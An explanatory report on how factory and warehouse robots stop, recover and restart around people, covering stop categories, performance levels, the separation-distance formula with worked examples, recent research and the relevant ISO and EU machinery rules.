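# How robots in factories and warehouses stop, recover and account for themselves around people

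## How a workplace robot responds when its plan fails

Industrial robots are programmable machines that lift, assemble, pack and carry things in factories and warehouses. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots in 2025, and a record 5 million were in operation that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Traditionally, a robot works behind a fence and stops when someone opens the gate, which settles most questions about how to keep people safe. Robots that share the floor with workers have no gate. When something goes wrong, they have to stop in the middle of a job, and then the software or a person has to restart it without hurting anyone.

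### The machines and their disturbances

The most familiar machine is the fixed arm, a chain of motor-driven joints mounted on the floor or a bench, with a gripper or tool at the end. An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) is a driverless vehicle that plans its own route. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors, calls it an "industrial mobile robot" and distinguishes it from an ordinary industrial truck because it carries no driver or passengers. A mobile manipulator is such a vehicle with an arm attached, so it can work at one station and then drive to the next. Humanoids are the newest of these machines. Hannover Messe's *Safety Becomes the Key to the Physical AI Era* (2026), an article from the German industrial trade fair, describes one humanoid, Agility Robotics' Digit, as a machine for factories, warehouses and logistics.

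How safe a robot is after it stops depends on its build. An arm with its brakes on stays where it is. A stationary AMR is an obstacle, and Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* asks for steps to keep robots from stopping in front of emergency exits, fire alarms or extinguishers. A two-legged robot that loses power may well fall over.

Three kinds of disturbance recur on shared floors: a person enters the robot's path, an object slips from the gripper or drops out of the cameras' view, or the situation differs from anything engineers built or trained the system to handle. OSHA's list of hazards includes a mobile robot driving into a worker and a gripper failing and releasing its part. OSHA also says that even conventional robots, which move predictably while the workpiece and surroundings stay constant, can move differently when either changes, and that complex programs contain movements so rare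 that workers may not expect them. Conditions on shared floors do change, and Hannover Messe mentions people walking in, pallets out of position, changing light and sensors that contradict each other.

Engineers call a situation out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data or conditions for which they trained or validated the system. A wet floor can be OOD for one vehicle and routine for another, and an OOD situation may look ordinary to a human. A learned vision model produces an output for any image, familiar or not, and a wrong output can have exactly the same form as a right one. Researchers therefore train separate failure detectors to flag such cases.

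In an invented example, a mobile manipulator carries totes, the open plastic boxes that warehouses use for small goods, down an aisle between two racks. A picker, a worker who collects items for orders, steps out from behind a rack a few metres ahead. Later in the run, an item slips from the gripper as the arm lifts it towards a tote. Further down the aisle, loose film from a pallet's torn plastic wrap reflects the ceiling lights and moves in the draught, so the robot's cameras return implausible distances.

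### Two layers of control

Two largely separate systems respond when a robot's plan fails. The task layer plans the route, recognises totes, moves the gripper and attempts to recover after a failure. Much of it may be learned software. The safety layer has its own sensors, logic and brakes, which engineers assess separately, and it can slow or stop the robot whatever the task layer commands. On a warehouse robot, it might consist of a laser scanner near the floor, a pair of processors and a circuit that cuts power to the motors.

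It covers safety functions, which are control functions whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Stopping when a person comes too close is a safety function, but finding a dropped item usually isn't.

According to *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the program that runs production normally doesn't meet the safety requirements, so the robot needs an independent two-channel protection system that can override the program and stop the robot. For a long time the industry thought safe monitoring wasn't worth the effort, until more powerful microprocessors made it practical.

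In a typical two-channel design, two processors handle the safety signals in parallel and compare their data. If something is wrong, they open a shut-down device, such as a power contactor (a heavy-duty switch), and feedback signals show whether it has opened. Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer of robot arms, says the channels monitor each other so that a single fault can't disable the protection.

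Keeping the safety layer small matters as much as duplicating it, because engineers can list the ways a scanner, two processors and a contactor might fail and test the reaction to each. They can't do this for a large neural network that turns camera images into movements, and the supplier may retrain that network next month. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the software section of the new edition of ISO 13849-1, the general standard for machine controls, contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. A manufacturer who wanted to move a learned person detector into the safety layer would therefore find no rules there written for grading it.

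The drawback of the split is crude detection. A simple scanner registers that something is inside a zone but doesn't distinguish a picker from a strip of loose film, so the robot stops for both. Needless stops waste time, which gives people a reason to tamper with the equipment. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition requires designers to minimise any motive for defeating safety functions. The scanner may also miss the dropped item if it rolls behind the robot, where a worker could trip over it.

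Some suppliers want to build safety further into the task computer. In June 2026 the chip company NVIDIA introduced Halos for Robotics, which spans computing hardware, system software, sensor data, safety applications and inspection. Agility Robotics is to be the first partner to use parts of it in Digit. The stated aim is to make safety part of the architecture from the start instead of adding it at the end. That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't justify letting the task software judge its own safety. Hannover Messe also notes that NVIDIA has announced tools and testing frameworks, not a guarantee.

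### How reliable a safety function has to be

Any safety function can fail, so engineers grade each one by performance level (PL). IDEC, a maker of industrial control components, describes PL as a measure of how well the safety-related parts of a control system perform a safety function under foreseeable conditions. Each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour. The bands below follow Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*.

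| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour of operation |
|---|---|
| a (lowest) | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| e (highest) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |

A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect anyone. For an injury to occur, a person also has to be in the way at the wrong moment. At the worse edge of PL d, one such failure would occur in about a million hours, or some 114 years of running day and night, but a large fleet at one site accumulates a million hours much sooner.

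Designers can derive the performance level (PL) they need from how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often or how long people are near it, and whether they could get out of the way. For industrial robots, the product standard ISO 10218 largely sets the level. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard's 2011 and 2025 editions. The 2011 edition generally required PL d. The 2025 edition keeps PL d for most robots, which it puts in Class II, and accepts PL b for a new Class I of small, slow robots. The moving structure of a Class I robot weighs at most 10 kg, moves at no more than 250 mm per second and exerts at most 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

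The failure rate behind these grades counts only cases where a function stops doing what its designers specified, so a function can meet its grade even if they specified the wrong thing. For example, a scanner can meet PL d while sweeping a plane at ankle height and missing a shelf that sticks out at chest height.

### Kinds of stop

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current edition of ISO 10218-1, distinguishes between emergency, protective and normal stops. A normal stop is part of ordinary operation, such as when a task ends. A safety function triggers a protective stop automatically, for instance when a picker enters the scanner's zone. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. Doosan Robotics, in *Safety-rated Stop Function*, tells users to treat the emergency stop as a complementary measure and not as a safeguard. A picker who is reading an order list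 may not notice the robot in time to press a button, and the nearest button may be on the robot that is about to hit her.

Engineers use three stop categories, numbered 0 to 2, to describe how a robot's motors come to rest, not what triggers the stop.

A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately and relies on the mechanical brakes to stop the arm. Its great advantage is that it doesn't need working drive electronics. But every joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* advises users to avoid category 0 stops unless they have no choice, because the joint brakes wear. According to DGUV, that wear makes the system less safe. An arm's stopping distance always depends on its load, speed and how far it is stretched out, and in category 0 it also depends on how hot, worn or dirty the brakes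 are.

A Category 1 stop keeps the power on while the motors slow the robot down, then cuts it once the robot is at rest. The arm stays on its path, and the brakes only have to hold it. But the stop depends on the drive electronics, which normally don't qualify for safety functions. If they failed during the stop, the robot could coast on or even accelerate. DGUV considers this unlikely but impossible to rule out, so a safe timer cuts the power after a set interval regardless. Newer controllers can also monitor the deceleration as it happens.

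In a category 2 stop, the robot slows under control and the power stays on afterwards. This suits a robot that stops often, because after categories 0 and 1 someone has to restart the machine. A powered motor can still move, so DGUV accepts category 2 for a protective stop only if the control system safely monitors that the robot is standing still. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 calls this function monitored standstill. A mobile manipulator could wait in that state, holding a tote, while a picker walks past.

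### From the stop to the restart

The complete response is roughly to detect the problem, slow or stop, diagnose the problem, choose a recovery behaviour, call a person if that fails, restart, and record what happened. A recovery behaviour is a planned action after a stop or failure, such as waiting, backing up, taking another route, looking again or grasping again. Real robots skip steps and return to earlier ones, and the hardest step differs among the three events in the aisle.

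The stop is the most important part of the robot's response to the picker. When the scanner detects her, the safety layer slows the robot and halts it if she keeps coming. A separation formula determines how early the slowing has to begin. Diagnosis hardly matters, because the robot has to stop whether the scanner has detected a person or a trolley. Waiting is the right recovery if she walks on, but if she stays to fill an order, the task layer can back the robot out and try another aisle.

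A dropped item may never involve the safety layer. The task software halts the arm when the gripper's fingers close further than they should or the load on the wrist disappears. It then has to find the item. If the item is in the tote or within reach, the robot can look again and regrasp it, but more attempts won't help if it is under a rack. A sensible design limits the number of attempts because each one moves an arm in a space that people may enter, and because an item in the aisle is a hazard that somebody should know about.

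Torn wrap is the worst of the three problems because the robot has to diagnose it using the cameras that are giving false readings. They may show an obstacle where there is only a reflection or, worse, free space where the pallet stands. The software could slow the robot, view the area from another angle and compare the cameras with the scanner. If the readings still disagree, it should call someone. A worker on the spot would quickly recognise the loose film and pull it off, but an operator on a video link might not recognise it.

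The safety layer has priority throughout, and a protective stop can interrupt any recovery. The formal requirements mostly concern how the robot stops and restarts. According to DGUV, a designer who specifies a safety function under the 2023 edition must state, among other things, the event that triggers it, the required reaction, the permitted response time, its priority over other functions and the conditions for a restart. None of these items covers how to get round a pedestrian or retrieve a dropped item, so a robot can satisfy them all and still be very bad at recovering.

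Restarting a stopped robot can also be dangerous. DGUV lists waiting positions and unexpected start-up among the typical dangers of robots, and a worker could easily mistake a waiting machine for one that is switched off. After an emergency stop, releasing the button must not set the robot moving; someone has to operate a separate start control. Where a safety function needs a manual reset, the 2023 edition of the control standard requires a monitored change of signal, so a taped-down button produces no valid reset. Other arrangements are less strict. On some Doosan arms, a user can resume work after a protective stop by pushing the arm, provided that the tool is inside a designated collaborative zone and the function is on. Vehicles that meet passers-by all day commonly move off by themselves once their detection zone is clear, which is practical, but a picker may still be crouching just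 outside it.

The last step is to record when the robot stopped, which layer commanded the stop, the sensor readings, which recovery was used, and who or what permitted the restart. If the picker later complains that the robot came too close, the log can show whether the safety layer halted it or the route planner happened to turn it away. Logs can establish what one robot did on one occasion, and records from many sites can indicate how often people get hurt, but neither can prove that the next encounter will go well. Calculations and acceptance tests can show that a robot stops in time under stated conditions, agreed rules can define what is acceptable, and experiments can compare ways of recovering. However, a working aisle may not match the assumed conditions.

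## Calculating how early a robot must slow down or stop

Speed and separation monitoring means slowing or stopping a robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. Sensors measure the gap between them, and the safety layer compares it with the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time. That distance changes with how fast the person and the robot are approaching each other. In principle, the controller has to calculate it for every pair of moving parts, such as a gripper and a hand. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, a study of a laser scanner guarding a robot arm, simplifies this by treating the person as a single rigid body.

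### The six terms of the formula

The usual formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on collaborative robots. As *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* sets it out, the protective separation distance is the sum of six shorter distances:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Imagine a person walking straight towards an arm while the arm swings towards her. The arm doesn't start braking the instant she comes into view. The scanner has to finish its measurement, the safety controller has to process it and the brakes have to engage, which together take the reaction time T<sub>r</sub>. The arm then needs a braking time T<sub>s</sub> to come to rest. She keeps walking during both, so at a speed v<sub>h</sub> she covers

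$$S_h = v_h (T_r + T_s)$$

During the reaction time, the arm continues at its initial speed v<sub>r</sub> and travels S<sub>r</sub> = v<sub>r</sub>T<sub>r</sub>. If it then slows uniformly, its average speed while braking is half that, so its braking distance is S<sub>s</sub> = ½v<sub>r</sub>T<sub>s</sub>. For a fixed deceleration a, this equals v<sub>r</sub>²/(2a), so a robot moving twice as fast needs four times the distance to brake.

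The other three terms are allowances. C is the intrusion allowance, the distance a hand or arm can get past the edge of the detection zone before the sensor registers it. For a light curtain, a row of beams across an opening, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives C as 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. The allowance is therefore zero for a curtain that detects 14 mm objects and 128 mm for one that detects 30 mm objects. Z<sub>d</sub> is the uncertainty in the person's measured position, and Z<sub>r</sub> is the uncertainty in the robot's. According to the LiDAR study, Z<sub>r</sub> is typically about 0.1 mm for a fixed arm, so it hardly matters there, but it is much larger for a vehicle that estimates its position from scans of the racks.

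Suppose the arm moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes uniformly in 0.3 seconds. The person walks at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed prescribed by ISO 13855, a general standard for positioning safeguards.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel during reaction and braking | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel during reaction | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
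| Robot's braking distance | ½ × 1.0 m/s × 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion allowance | assumed | 0.20 m |
| Both position uncertainties | assumed | 0.10 m |
| **Protective separation distance** | | **1.19 m** |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the distance. Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm, because the person and the robot both keep moving at full speed.

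A designer has to use the worst-case reaction time. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, the general safety standards require designers to use worst-case software execution times and allow for hardware faults. If a neural network usually finds a person in 50 milliseconds but occasionally takes 200, the calculation must use 200. The paper's framework omits the robot's braking distance, on the grounds that its main aim is to keep the robot from stopping. That is hard to justify in a safety calculation, because the robot may have to stop anyway. In the example above, the omission would shorten the calculated distance by 15 cm.

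Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 revision of the main robot standard moved the formulas from the technical specification into Annex L of ISO 10218-2, the part that covers complete robot applications. ISO (2025) lists that annex as normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it, though whether the law requires it is a separate question. When an arm is mounted on a mobile platform or driverless truck, the standard doesn't cover hazards from the vehicle's travel, so Annex L applies only to the arm's movements.

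ISO 10218-2 refers specifically to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, so designers who follow the robot standard to the letter still have to use that edition, although a 2024 edition exists. Drives and Controls, a trade publication, gives the newer edition's formula as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z. It has the familiar structure of an approach speed K multiplied by a time T, plus further distances.

### The permitted speed at each distance

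An arm doesn't have to stop as soon as someone comes within 1.19 m, because a slower arm needs less room. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) turns the formula round to give the highest safe speed at the current gap S:

$$v_{max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(S - C)} - aT_r - v_h$$

Here C stands for all the allowances together. The arm in the example brakes at about 3.3 m/s², and its limits are as follows.

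| Gap between person and arm | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 1.19 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.78 m/s |
| 0.80 m | 0.52 m/s |
| 0.60 m | 0.23 m/s |
| 0.46 m | 0 |

The arm must have stopped by the time the person is 0.46 m away. The person would cover 16 cm of that distance before the brakes engaged, and the allowances account for the other 30 cm. Slowing down gradually lets the arm keep working while someone walks past at a distance, but it needs a sensor that measures the gap continuously.

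### A vehicle at a blind corner

The calculation so far depends on the sensors detecting the person in time. In a warehouse aisle, racks often prevent that.

An AMR drives along an aisle at 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s². It travels 0.45 m before it starts to brake and another 0.75 m while braking, so it needs 1.2 m and 1.3 seconds to stop. A picker walks out from behind a rack at 1.6 m/s, and the scanner first detects her when she is 1.0 m from the vehicle's path. She reaches the path 0.625 seconds later, when the vehicle has been braking for 0.325 seconds. It is still moving at about 1 m/s and needs another 34 cm to stop.

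Whether the vehicle hits her depends on where she crosses its path. If she crosses more than 1.2 m ahead of the point where the scanner detected her, the vehicle stops before reaching her. If she crosses less than 0.86 m ahead, the front of the vehicle has already passed and she may walk into its side. Between those distances, she steps in front of the moving vehicle and has to clear its path before it arrives.

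To stop before she reaches the path, the vehicle must lose all its speed in 0.325 seconds of braking. At 1.5 m/s², it can therefore approach at about 0.49 m/s, a third of its original speed. Doubling the deceleration would raise this limit to about 0.98 m/s, but halving the reaction time would raise it only to 0.71 m/s. Detecting the picker earlier helps most. If the scanner could detect her 2 m from the path, perhaps because the site had cleared the lowest shelf at the end of the rack, the vehicle could approach at 1.4 m/s with its original brakes. A camera above the junction could give the same warning, but the site could rely on it for the higher speed only if the camera and its radio link were part of the safety layer.

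Without such changes, the obvious solution is to limit the robot's speed before every blind corner, but this slows every trip, including the great majority on which nobody is around the corner.

### What "at rest before contact" guarantees

If every input to the calculation is correct or pessimistic, no moving part of the robot will strike the person. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* describes the aim as stopping the robot before an approaching human can touch it. This guarantee matters because a heavy arm at full speed can kill.

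The formula doesn't rule out contact. A picker looking at her order list can walk into a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s, and if the gripper is holding a sharp piece of sheet metal, she can still be hurt. She can also trip over a stopped vehicle. The formula doesn't account for how braking affects the robot, which may drop a raised load or fall over.

The measured gap also has to account for the robot's tool and anything it carries. The aerospace paper includes the tool and any attached part when it calculates the space that a robot could sweep through while stopping. If a tote sticks out 30 cm beyond the gripper but the controller still uses the dimensions of an empty gripper, it will overestimate the gap by 30 cm.

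### When the assumptions are wrong

The walking speed of 1.6 m/s is a convention, and people sometimes run. If the person in the arm example ran at 3 m/s, the required distance would rise from 1.19 m to 1.75 m. At the blind corner, a picker running at that speed would reach the path after a third of a second, so the vehicle would have to approach at about 5 cm/s.

Designers sometimes assume that a person approaches more slowly than the standard walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses a maximum of 0.8 m/s, citing the size of the workspace, and calculates a separation of about 0.35 m for a small robot arm moving at 0.3 m/s. At the standard walking speed, the same robot would need 0.53 m. The lower speed may suit someone who stands at a bench and barely moves her feet, but her hands can move faster. ISO 13855 uses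 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm, which would increase the separation to 0.63 m.

The robot's approach speed can be uncertain too. On a mobile manipulator, the arm may reach forward while the base drives forward, and the two speeds add up. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a harder case, where a walking humanoid can approach the light curtain meant to keep people away from it. Its stopping time also depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. The paper proposes limiting the robot's speed and route and using the longest measured stopping time to calculate a bound for positioning the curtain. It does not call this bound a certified separation.

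Wear and load lengthen a robot's stopping distance, so they increase the separation it needs from people. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2.0 m/s². With 0.33 m of allowances, it needs a separation of 1.90 m. If its reaction time increases by 60 milliseconds, its braking weakens to 1.2 m/s² and sensing uncertainty grows by 10 cm, the required separation rises to about 2.86 m. The weaker braking accounts for 70 cm of that increase.

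In this hypothetical example, a monitor that still uses the original 1.90 m would accept a measured gap of 2.0 m as safe, even though the robot is 86 cm too close. Yang and colleagues recommend recalculating the distance with tested limits for reaction time and braking, and adjusting maintenance intervals and operating restrictions to account for any deterioration. They also point out that periodic checks of the margin don't prove that it stayed positive between them.

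A heavier load or a slippery floor can lengthen a vehicle's braking distance. If the brakes can exert only a fixed force, doubling the total mass halves the deceleration, so the AMR at the blind corner would need 1.5 m to brake instead of 0.75 m. On a slippery floor, tyre grip limits the deceleration. Decelerating at 1.5 m/s² on a level floor requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.15. Dry concrete easily provides this, but on an oily patch with a coefficient of 0.1 the same vehicle would slide for about 1.15 m. No formula can supply the brake force or the friction coefficient, so somebody has to measure the stopping distance with the heaviest load and on the worst floor that the site allows.

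Each correction for a bad assumption increases the distance at which a robot must slow down or stop. A robot that often meets people would spend much of its shift slowing down or standing still, so researchers look for ways to recover some of the lost time.

### Control barrier functions

One approach is to predict the encounter more accurately and build the separation limit into the control of the motors. A control barrier function assigns each state of the system a number, h, which is positive in a safe state and zero at the edge. All states in which h is zero or more form the safe set. The controller may command any motion that satisfies the condition

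$$\dot{h} \geq -\gamma h$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a constant that the designer chooses. If h is a distance and γ is 10 per second, a robot with 20 cm of margin may use it up at no more than 2 m/s. With 2 cm left the limit is 0.2 m/s, and at zero the margin may not shrink at all. As long as the robot starts in the safe set and always has a command available that meets the condition, it stays in the set.

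In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) applied this to a ceiling-mounted UR10e, an industrial arm from Universal Robots. Their h is the smallest predicted gap between the person and the robot if the robot began a worst-case stop now, minus a minimum of 25 cm. The prediction includes the person's acceleration, so the arm needn't stop for a picker who is already slowing down. The conventional method treats the person as walking towards the arm at a constant speed until it has stopped.

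They built two controllers around this condition. Method I follows the task as closely as it can but may dodge to any side. Method II mainly speeds up and slows down along the planned path and stays within a narrow tube around it. The baseline was a conventional speed limit that can slow or stop the arm but never moves it off its path. In simulation, all three did the same pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds (a little over four hours) with the same recording of human movement.

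| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Mean speed, as a share of planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41 | 100% | 0.15 |
| Method I | 994 | 62.91% | not applicable |
| Method II | 789 | 92.91% | 0.81 |

Parma and colleagues attribute the baseline's low output to frequent complete stops. They don't report how often any of the controllers stopped, so the laps and mean speed are only indirect evidence of how many stops were avoided. Method I completed the most laps but missed more than a third of its waypoints, and its dodging moved the robot into the operator's workspace.

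The study's headline figure, a 63% lower trajectory error, compares Method II with Method I in simulation, where the mean deviation was 1.4 cm with Method II and 3.8 cm with Method I. On the real arm, the deviations were 1.1 cm and 2.3 cm, a reduction of about half. The comparison excludes the conventional baseline because it can't leave its path.

Method II's large gain in laps over the baseline could come from predicting the person's movement more accurately, from letting the arm move aside, or from both, and the experiment doesn't show which. The person in the simulation was a recording and couldn't react to the arm. A real worker might back away from a robot that keeps moving beside her, or get used to it and come closer.

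Parma and colleagues write that their framework "mathematically guarantees safety", but the guarantee holds only while a suitable command exists, and a sudden human movement can leave none. At some moments in their test on the real arm, the predicted gap was below the minimum and the arm was still moving towards the person. She had approached too quickly, and the motors couldn't reverse the arm at once. They suggest a larger minimum gap, which would lose some of the time saved.

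The software also missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of control cycles and repeated the previous command each time. At 500 cycles a second, that is about one miss every eight minutes, though each is very short. The optimiser ran in Python on an ordinary desktop processor. Results like these support using the method in the task layer, with a separate safety layer that can still stop the arm.

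### Fitting the zone to the traffic

A factory can also choose better detection zones without changing the robot's controller. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this approach in two working production cells at two companies. In each cell, a laser scanner watches a protective field, where any intrusion stops the robot, and a wider warning field, where an intrusion slows it down.

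A large protective field lets the robot move fast, but people who are only passing by keep triggering stops. Shrinking the field reduces these stops, but the robot must then move more slowly or brake harder, and heavy arms can't always brake harder. The best size therefore depends on how many people walk past, which is unknown when the cell is new.

Bajrami and colleagues installed a depth camera that recorded where people stood and walked over several shifts. Software estimated each person's posture and distinguished those working at the cell from those walking past. The researchers then replayed the recorded paths against each candidate field, counted the stops it would have caused, and picked the field with the lowest total loss from stops and reduced speed. Every candidate still had to satisfy the separation formula with a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, even in spots that people rarely enter.

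In one cell, the method reduced the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. Bajrami and colleagues call the results indicative because they studied only two cells and confidentiality agreements prevent them from publishing all the data. The replay also relies on people walking the same way after the field changes, but some might well walk closer to the robot once it stops less often.

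The output is only advice because the camera isn't part of the safety layer. It can miss someone behind a fixture or misjudge a distance on a reflective surface, and nobody has shown that it fails rarely enough to control a protective stop. A safety engineer reviews each proposal, updates the risk assessment and puts the new field through the normal acceptance procedure. The scanner still provides the protection. If the camera is wrong, the field may be inefficient but should still be large enough. The two companies agreed to the installation only on this condition.

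Even so, both companies were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance tests, and the researchers found no others willing to take part. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that the method would be most useful before a cell goes into service, when there is no accepted safety concept to change. But the method needs camera data from a working cell, and traffic around the two cells differed so much that a field suited to one didn't seem to transfer readily to the other.

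## What safety standards and machinery law require

The separation formula comes from a standard, and standards are voluntary. Committees of manufacturers, users, safety institutes and authorities negotiate standards, which bind only those who claim to follow them or sign a contract that refers to them. Machinery law binds everyone, but it mostly states aims, such as that a machine must not start unexpectedly, and leaves the engineering details to standards.

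The main European law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. According to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, the Regulation sets mandatory requirements, and harmonised standards supply most of the technical details. European standards bodies write these standards to support the law. Once the European Commission has officially listed a standard, authorities presume that a machine that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

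### Which standard covers which machine

ISO 10218 covers robot arms in two parts. Part 1 is for the manufacturer, who supplies the arm without a gripper or a set task. Part 2 is for the integrator, the company that turns the arm into a working installation. The current Part 2, published in February 2025 (ISO, 2025), covers everything from design and commissioning to maintenance and disposal, but not the travel hazards of a vehicle that carries the arm.

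Vehicles come under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, which covers many AMRs. The second edition, issued in June 2023, has new requirements for normal and operational stops, among others (ISO, 2023). The standard also covers braking, stability, detecting people in the vehicle's path and avoiding automatic restart. A binding annex covers how operating zones must be prepared, so conformity depends partly on the building where the vehicle works.

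For the mobile manipulator that handles totes, ISO 10218 covers the arm as it reaches into a shelf, and ISO 3691-4 covers the vehicle as it drives down the aisle. The most dangerous situations may involve both. The vehicle might brake hard while the arm holds a heavy tote at full reach, or the arm might swing out past the edge of the vehicle's detection zone. An integrator who has worked through each standard separately may not have considered either case.

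The wording of ISO 10218 adds to the confusion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the 2025 edition includes mobile platforms in its definition of an industrial robot, which they read as extending the standard's scope. They also report that Part 2 excludes mobility. Both can be true if an arm on a platform counts as an industrial robot but another standard covers the hazards of driving it around.

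European Union law treats machines that work together as an integral whole as one machine, and the manufacturer's risk assessment must include how they interact. A warehouse operator that bolts a robot arm onto a vehicle for its own use is the manufacturer of the combined machine, so it must do the risk assessment itself.

ISO's planned standard for industrial mobile robots, ISO 26058-1, was still a working draft in June 2026. It was several stages short of publication, so nobody can claim to conform to it yet. According to ISO, it will exclude the industrial trucks that ISO 3691-4 covers, as well as robots that have to balance actively, for which there is a separate proposal. A second part on integration is to follow. If the base under an arm counts as an industrial truck, the arm and base could still fall under different standards even after ISO has finished both parts.

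The United States is further ahead on standards for mobile robots with arms. Its standard for robot arms, ANSI/A3 R15.06, is the national version of ISO 10218. A separate standard, ANSI/A3 R15.08, covers three types of industrial mobile robot, one of which is a mobile platform with an arm.

| Standard | Machines | Status | Coverage of a mobile manipulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Robot arms and their applications | Current editions from 2025 | The arm, without the hazards of travel |
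| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks, including many AMRs | Second edition, 2023 | The vehicle, if it counts as a truck |
| ISO 26058-1 | Industrial mobile robots other than trucks | Working draft in June 2026 | Open until the text is final |
| ANSI/A3 R15.06 | Robot arms in the United States | 2025 edition | As ISO 10218 |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots in the United States | Part 1 from 2020, Part 2 from 2023 | Vehicle and arm together |

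### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

Hartmann and colleagues explain that the new edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", which includes the workpiece, the task program and the supporting machines as well as the robot. A light arm with rounded edges may be harmless when it hands over cardboard boxes but dangerous when it holds a knife, so whether people may work beside it depends on more than the arm. The list of tasks that the integrator has to consider has grown from 10 to 22 and now includes changing the application and reinstalling the cell.

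Most of ISO/TS 15066 has moved into Part 2, including the separation formulas and the method for power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits. The method distinguishes transient contact, where the person's body can recoil, from quasi-static contact, where the robot traps part of the body against something. The limits cover 29 regions of the body. They are in an informative annex, which gives non-binding guidance, but the main text refers to them and requires integrators to measure the forces and pressures.

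The revision also gives several safety functions their own clauses. These include monitored standstill, separate limits on the robot's stopping time and stopping distance, and a restart interlock, which keeps a stopped robot from moving again by itself.

Those two limits matter for the separation formula, which includes the time the robot takes to stop. Under the 2011 edition, manufacturers had to measure this time for every robot. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition requires these measurements only for robots without the limiting functions. Manufacturers must test those robots at 33, 66 and 100% of their maximum speed, load and reach, and must now include category 2 stops. For a robot with the limiting functions, the integrator can use the configured limit in the formula.

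The change from PL d to PL b greatly relaxes the requirement for Class I robots. At the highest failure rate PL b allows, a safety function fails dangerously about once in 11 years of continuous running, compared with once in 114 years for PL d. The relaxation is defensible because these robots can exert so little force. But the integrator still has to assess the tool, because the class depends only on the robot, and even 50 newtons do more damage through a blade than through a rubber pad.

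ISO 10218-1 now also covers cybersecurity, but only as far as it affects safety, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an overview from the American National Standards Institute. Manufacturers and integrators have to assess whether an attacker could create a physical danger, for example by switching off a safety function over the network. If so, they need countermeasures such as user authentication or encrypted connections. The standard also has rules for setting safety parameters in software, including checksums that reveal whether someone has changed the size of a protective field.

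Hartmann and colleagues expect the extra measurement and paperwork to raise engineering costs even for simple applications, which could slow the adoption of robots that work beside people. They also think that leading manufacturers already do much of what the revision requires. Both predictions come from comparing the texts rather than from studying factories.

### Starting again after a stop

European law allows a machine to start only when someone deliberately operates a control provided for that purpose. The same rule applies to restarting after a stoppage, whatever the cause. However, a machine in automatic mode may restart without anyone's intervention if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. An AMR that waits for a picker and then drives on relies on this exception.

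Whether an automatic restart is safe depends largely on what the sensor can detect. A light curtain detects a person only as she crosses it. Once she is standing next to the arm, the beams are clear again, so a robot that restarted when they cleared could hit her. A cell guarded by a light curtain therefore needs a restart interlock and a manual reset, unless another sensor covers the space inside. A laser scanner that monitors the whole floor of the cell keeps detecting her until she leaves, which makes an automatic restart much easier to justify. But if she can climb onto a platform above the scanner's plane, the scanner no longer detects her, and the robot could restart while she is still inside.

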